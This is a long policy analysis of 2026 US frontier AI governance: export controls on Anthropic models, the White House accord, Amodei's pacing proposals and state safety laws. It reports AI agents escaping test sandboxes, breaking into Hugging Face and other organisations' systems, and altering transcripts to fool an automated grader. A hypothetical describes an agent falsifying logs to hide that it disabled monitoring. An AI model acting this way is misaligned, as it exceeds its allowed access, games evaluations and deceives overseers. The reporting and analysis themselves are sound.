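Anthropic's technical staff met officials virtually every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign staff.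 *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

The more dangerous model returned first, and the one with the stronger filters stayed offline. This makes sense if the government cared most about who the users were, because it could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. The first letter looks careless, because Rozenshtein had warned that a ban covering Anthropic's foreign staff could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the government took two weeks to exempt them.

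For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure does not measure resistance to new techniques. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks, and says it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to them.

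CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its findings, but if Anthropic's account is right, it weakens the case for the order. When a congresswoman asked Kessler in July who had assessed the danger, he pointed to CAISI.

The new filter wrongly refused some requests. Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. After Fable's return, some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The company said it would keep refining the classifier.

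Anthropic made further commitments to the government. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised:

- early access for government testers to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them;
- quick notice to officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.

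Much of this built on cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale rates a technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they could at least have argued about the same question on 12 June.

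The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the matter was settled by private letters, which left no published standard for what triggers or ends such an order. The think tank worries that companies will be less open about weaknesses in their models if disclosure can lead to a recall.

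### OpenAI's limited release

On the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which describes it as the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days earlier, and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

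OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request and had shared the list of participants with the government. It did not think this arrangement should become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them, but accepted it as the quickest way to a general release.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model, and OpenAI released it to everyone two days later. A White House official disputed the word "cleared". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release a model and to whom. This was legally correct. OpenAI had no order to appeal and could have refused,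 but it would have been refusing officials who had just forced its closest rival to withdraw two products.

### An emergency brake, a licence or a punishment

The government's defenders can describe the order as an emergency measure. A credible company had reported a flaw in the safeguards of an unusually capable model. Officials reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and it declined. Export control was then the quickest tool available, and the administration said from the start that it wanted the model back on sale once Anthropic had repaired it. On this view, a short precautionary halt doesn't require proof that a disaster was coming.

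But the order was poorly suited to the danger. It covered only foreign persons, so American criminals were kept from using the bypass only because Anthropic could not separate them from its foreign users. Other models that could find the same flaws also stayed on the market. A narrower order could have given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique and required a recall only if it failed. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks such intermediate remedies, as well as a standard process for evaluating the risk.

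Those who see the order as punishment point first to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", and Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had less to do with foreign use of AI than with Anthropic itself. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models from other labs.

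The request to OpenAI is the best evidence against this reading, since it restricted a favoured supplier's model within two weeks. Officials had also been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April, and they dropped the order after changes that required fairly little of the company. The treatment was still unequal, because OpenAI received a request and kept selling its older models, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. That difference may reflect Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable rather than its politics, but it is unclear whether the company had a fair chance to respond. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration had contacted the company on the Friday of the order.

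The record fits an improvised licensing regime better than it fits either of the other readings. Within a month the government had decided which organisations could use one lab's model and had asked for limits on who could use another's first, and it published no criteria for either decision. Officials and critics cited rivalry with China on both sides of the argument, with Lutnick warning of the risk from Chinese intelligence and Stamos complaining that the order helped Chinese hackers. Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, but it wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

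Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next lab come forward under a voluntary scheme. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not.

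## Company calls for a slower pace and the White House accord

In the cases described so far, governments put pressure on the labs, but in 2026 the labs also pressed the government for binding rules on themselves and their competitors. Trump responded in September with a one-page agreement under which the companies police themselves.

### Amodei's June proposal

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic called for a statutory power to block dangerous models. In an accompanying essay of 10 June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical inspection before they carry passengers.

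Until then Anthropic had supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. Amodei had feared that detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where he thought 95% of the effort to comply with a rigid list of requirements could easily go to things that turn out to matter little. Laws are also much harder to change than a company's own policy. By June he thought Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks definite enough for Congress to act.

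Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a federal agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Under such a law, Lutnick would have needed an outside assessment of Fable 5 before taking it off the market.

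Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect.

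### The break-ins and the July letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, but began to communicate through a software repository that the sandboxes shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face, expecting to find some of the test's answers there, and then altered the transcripts of their work to trick the automated grader.

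METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, METR found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed.

Other labs had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed a testing incident (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September the evaluation lab Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites (Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026)).

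The pre-release check in Amodei's June plan would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model. Any rule meant to stop such accidents has to cover what a lab does with a model internally.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that labs may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of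 Meta's superintelligence lab.

The letter asks for the means to slow down later, which made it easier to sign than a call to slow down immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could support it without agreeing on how serious the danger is or whether it is time to act. Sam Altman did not sign. In an interview published the same day, he said the industry might have to pace itself, but in a way that "does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like collusion among the labs (AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026)).

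### The September call for a slowdown

Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face agents had gone far beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

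The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while keeping restrictions on chips. Amodei thought the second step would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

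Hosting evaluators was the only step Anthropic promised to take alone. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not cut a finding because it was unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this lets others check what Anthropic does without making it slow down.

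Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call within two days. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told him that there was too much alarmism and that companies could choose their own pace.

### The accord, clause by clause

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where he and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Huang. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore lacked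 the signature of Microsoft, which develops its own models and had agreed in May to let CAISI test them.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the accord's text. The accord first makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", then commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four "layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins. Because this layer covers training, it goes further than the voluntary tests Trump had set up in June, which apply to models about to go on sale. But apart from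 the hacking clause, it mostly requires companies to monitor their models, and the text names no capability that would oblige a company to stop.

An internal team comes next, with the power to check that the controls work and make sure someone fixes any problems. Many labs already had such teams.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed.

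The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company addresses their findings. OpenAI already had a board committee overseeing its safety decisions.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to slow development. In the last clause, the signatories say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they will take the steps whether or not the law requires them.

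Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord commits companies to less than the labs' own safety frameworks, which include capability thresholds. It has no penalty for companies that ignore it and does not require them to publish audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its auditor and agree with it on how to test. If the two disagree about whether a problem is serious, the company's directors decide. Voluntary promises were familiar, since President Biden had obtained them from AI companies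 in July and September 2023, but by 2026 the companies knew what their models could do when they escaped.

### Deadlines and compliance so far

For two months the accord had no deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and announced some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. The signatories committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

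None of these dates had passed by 5 December, so nobody can yet say who has complied. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves.

Anthropic has publicly gone further than the other labs. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to The American Conservative, has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. OpenAI promised the same access in September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judged that neither lab was giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect, but he still thought it valuable that they let evaluators in at all.

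Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now works at Transluce, had expected such difficulties. He told the Associated Press in September that it was unclear what "embedded" would mean and whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly while remaining independent. He also noted that the companies were not asking for more oversight from CAISI, the government office equipped to provide it.

### The November plan for legislation

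On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, and this time he asked for government power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts:

- Labs would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each lab.
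- A lab would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to develop the next one.
- Models could advance past set capability levels only if safeguards had improved to match.

The newest idea is a waiting period before a lab uses a finished model to help build its successor by writing code and running experiments. Without a wait, a hidden fault in the model, such as a habit of cheating on tests, may affect the successor before anyone notices. The wait would give people time to look for such faults. A review before public release cannot do this, because a lab can use a model internally for months without releasing it.

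Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company has also postponed the main training of its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

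The gap between 14 days and 90 explains why Amodei wants a law, though it is easy to criticise. A lab that waits three months while its rivals don't wait at all falls behind, but labs keep their relative positions if they all wait. He also wrote that a single company abandoning its voluntary promises could endanger the public, which is his main objection to relying on the accord.

In a memo the same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis, also that day, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report). Amodei's plan was more detailed but is still an outline. It does not set the capability levels, and a speed limit is hard to check. The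 New Indian Express notes that the arms treaties Amodei cites as a model capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inside American labs the embedded evaluators could do the checking, which makes the quality of their access more important.

Mowshowitz doubts the risk assessments would mean much. Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept its own framework alongside it, so he expects a less scrupulous lab could write reports for the regulator that had little effect on its work.

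Some politicians think the approach is too weak. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first objection would disappear if every country stopped together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of slowing down served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for stronger measures.

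### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage, often against smaller competitors. Sacks first accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, when the company supported California's transparency law. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could help the whole industry (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

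Sacks renewed his criticism the day after Amodei's September essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman, and if their unreleased models were frightening, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption to form a cartel and a government approval process that would override product liability. If they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he wrote, it would look like blackmail.

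This is partly fair, since either company could have delayed a model and both have since done so. But if two firms set the pace, each loses ground by slowing alone, and the antitrust plaintiffs are already suing over a promise to slow together. Sacks's advice works only as long as each company will accept being overtaken by the other.

Sacks's allies made a good point about liability in September. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. It noted that Amodei's essay did not mention liability. His November plan does, and he rejects the trade that Sacks suspected. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every rule, and states could pass stricter laws, as Illinois has done with audits.

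After the November essay, Sacks wrote that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Anthropic's June thresholds largely address the second objection, since a firm adapting a small model would fall far below 10^25 operations and $500 million in revenue. They do less for a well-funded newcomer that has just crossed them. Accenture's contract costs Anthropic an average of $200 million a year, which is 40% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. A smaller lab could buy a cheaper audit, but the cost would still weigh more heavily on it than on Anthropic. Anthropic also wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, because dangerous models will become cheaper to train. That makes sense for safety, and it would bring smaller developers under the rules.

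The American Conservative calls open models possibly the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic, and Townhall names Meta as the rival with most to lose. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and can afford any audit, but a regulator with the power to block releases would hurt it. An open model can't be recalled once it is released, so a regulator would have to be surer about one before approving it, and might approve fewer. Safety advocates reply that the extra caution is justified because a downloaded model can have its safeguards removed. Meta signed the accord, and Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for standards across the industry.

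Most complaints on behalf of small developers come from investors like Sacks and from conservative commentators. The smaller labs that spoke up in August complained instead that they could not read the rules of the government's testing scheme. A published law with a clear threshold would help with that.

Anthropic could also gain in ways largely unrelated to compliance costs. It was preparing to go public, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" that would attract investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that regulation should shape the industry but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Requiring every company to wait equally would help preserve that lead. But a rule that covered only the strongest models would give rivals time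 to catch up, so the benefit to Anthropic depends on where Congress sets the threshold.

Sacks's complaint about METR is more specific. The American Conservative reports that METR received some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in concerned OpenAI, so it doesn't show how METR would treat Anthropic. The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the lab choose the evaluator. Amodei's plan allows a government agency to do the testing, while the accord that Sacks welcomed leaves the choice of evaluator to the company.

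## State laws, federal preemption and voters

The White House accord is not binding and Congress has not acted on Amodei's proposal, so the only American statutes written for frontier labs are state laws, one each in California, New York and Illinois. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, but the Congress that voters elected in November 2026 is less likely to help it do so.

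### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

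A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. The federal government's voluntary testing scheme covers only models being prepared for release.

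SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not. This gives some legal force to safety policies that were once only promises. The developer still writes the framework, though, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not let California stop a model's release.

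New York and Illinois copied most of this, including the two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and to pay a share of the cost of supervising it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will administer the law and may add reporting requirements.

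The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest, because it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This is stricter than the White House accord, which doesn't require companies to publish audits. But the developer still chooses its auditor, and the auditor mostly checks whether the developer followed its own rules.

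| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
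| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large lab with customers in all three states find that a coding agent the company uses has been falsifying its logs to hide that it was switching off the monitoring software. Nobody set this up as a test, and the lab concludes that the behaviour makes a catastrophic cyberattack materially more likely. All three laws count this as a critical safety incident even though no one has been hurt, because their definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

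The lab must report to New York's new office and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Its California report is due by 16 March. If the agent had been endangering someone's life, for instance by tampering with hospital equipment, each law would have required the lab to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A lab that missed all three reports could owe up to $3 million for a first offence, and up to $7 million if it had broken the New York and Illinois laws before.

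These fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined. Developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not apply to them.

The definition of an incident also leaves out a lot. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not kill anyone. They altered records to fool an automated grader, but OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The public might not learn how a state settled such a question, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor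 a yearly report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

The computing threshold is another weakness, because a lab that learns to train a more capable model with less computation could drop below 10^26 operations and not have to report on it. California's legislators foresaw this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

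None of these laws would have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon. All three exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### How New York's bill lost its ban on dangerous releases

The RAISE Act was stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, that version would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

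Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a test based on computing costs with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

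The new text drops the ban on dangerous releases and instead requires a large developer to describe how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The old text would have made it illegal for a lab to release a model it judged unreasonably dangerous. Now the lab breaks the law if it skips a review it promised, or if its own framework had ruled out the release.

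It is hard to say how much lobbying contributed to this. Technology companies had campaigned heavily against SB 1047, and MultiState, which tracks state legislation, expected a similar "tsunami" against the RAISE Act. The result suited an industry that wanted one set of rules. But Hochul's stated objection was reasonable, since "unreasonable risk" is vague, and a ban that depends on the developer's own judgement gives a lab a reason not to look too closely. A legislature that wanted to keep the ban could have had someone else make the judgement, but it would have had to set up an agency able to do so.

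Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have become a de facto national standard because no leading lab will stay out of those states.

### The federal campaign against state laws

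Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium on them in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It begins with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so he told federal agencies to pressure the states in other ways. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The commerce secretary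 was to publish a list of state laws that conflict with national policy, and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. That money comes from BEAD, a programme that pays for internet connections in places that lack them. It is what is left after a state has paid for its networks.

The lawsuits are the most direct threat, but without a federal statute on frontier AI the Justice Department has few legal grounds to sue. Preemption normally requires a federal law that conflicts with the state's, and neither the accord nor the testing order binds companies. The department could argue instead that a state is unconstitutionally regulating commerce nationwide. The Supreme Court made that harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even if the pigs were raised in other states.

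The administration has nevertheless had some success without winning in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The privacy organisation EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

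A White House letter may have been enough to kill an AI bill in Utah. The bill, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, was much like SB 53 but added a duty to protect children who use chatbots. A House committee approved it unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force, so Fiefia had nothing to appeal. The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

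On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant to displace state law even when it did not say so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even if the theory holds for Colorado's law, it is weaker against California's SB 53, because there is no federal scheme on catastrophic risk for SB 53 to conflict with.

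In November the Justice Department merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, whose main job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can clearly displace the state laws, and in 2026 some members of both parties were willing to consider doing so. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).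 On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the block, warning that the industry would use it to challenge other state measures in court.

The sponsors then broke the draft into smaller bills. The House Science Committee cleared eleven of them in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most advanced models to write risk plans, report safety incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Trahan's office acknowledged that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

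The main dispute is over Section 9(b). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the clause to "floor preemption", which would make the federal rules a minimum and override only state laws that protect people less.

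Trahan had not published the new text by the end of November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, the danger that Amodei's waiting period is meant to address.

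A federal floor would produce its own disputes. Illinois requires a report within 72 hours and sends it to two agencies. If a federal law allowed five days but required far more detail, a court would probably have to decide which law was "more protective".

### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of preemption point to the number of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in a debate on 1 December that states may define the same product differently, and that some already make contradictory demands, such as requiring companies to check users' ages while limiting the data they need to do so. He argued that small firms suffer most and that some may leave a state rather than comply (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption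 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, which CCIA assumed rather than measured.

The complaint about conflicting rules is fair for AI law in general but much weaker for the frontier laws, which apply only to a few very large companies and define their terms in nearly the same way. A lab that meets the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also meets the 15-day one. All three laws let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, although Illinois does so only if the rule also requires outside audits. California and Illinois accept part of the industry's argument, since they bar their own cities from regulating frontier developers.

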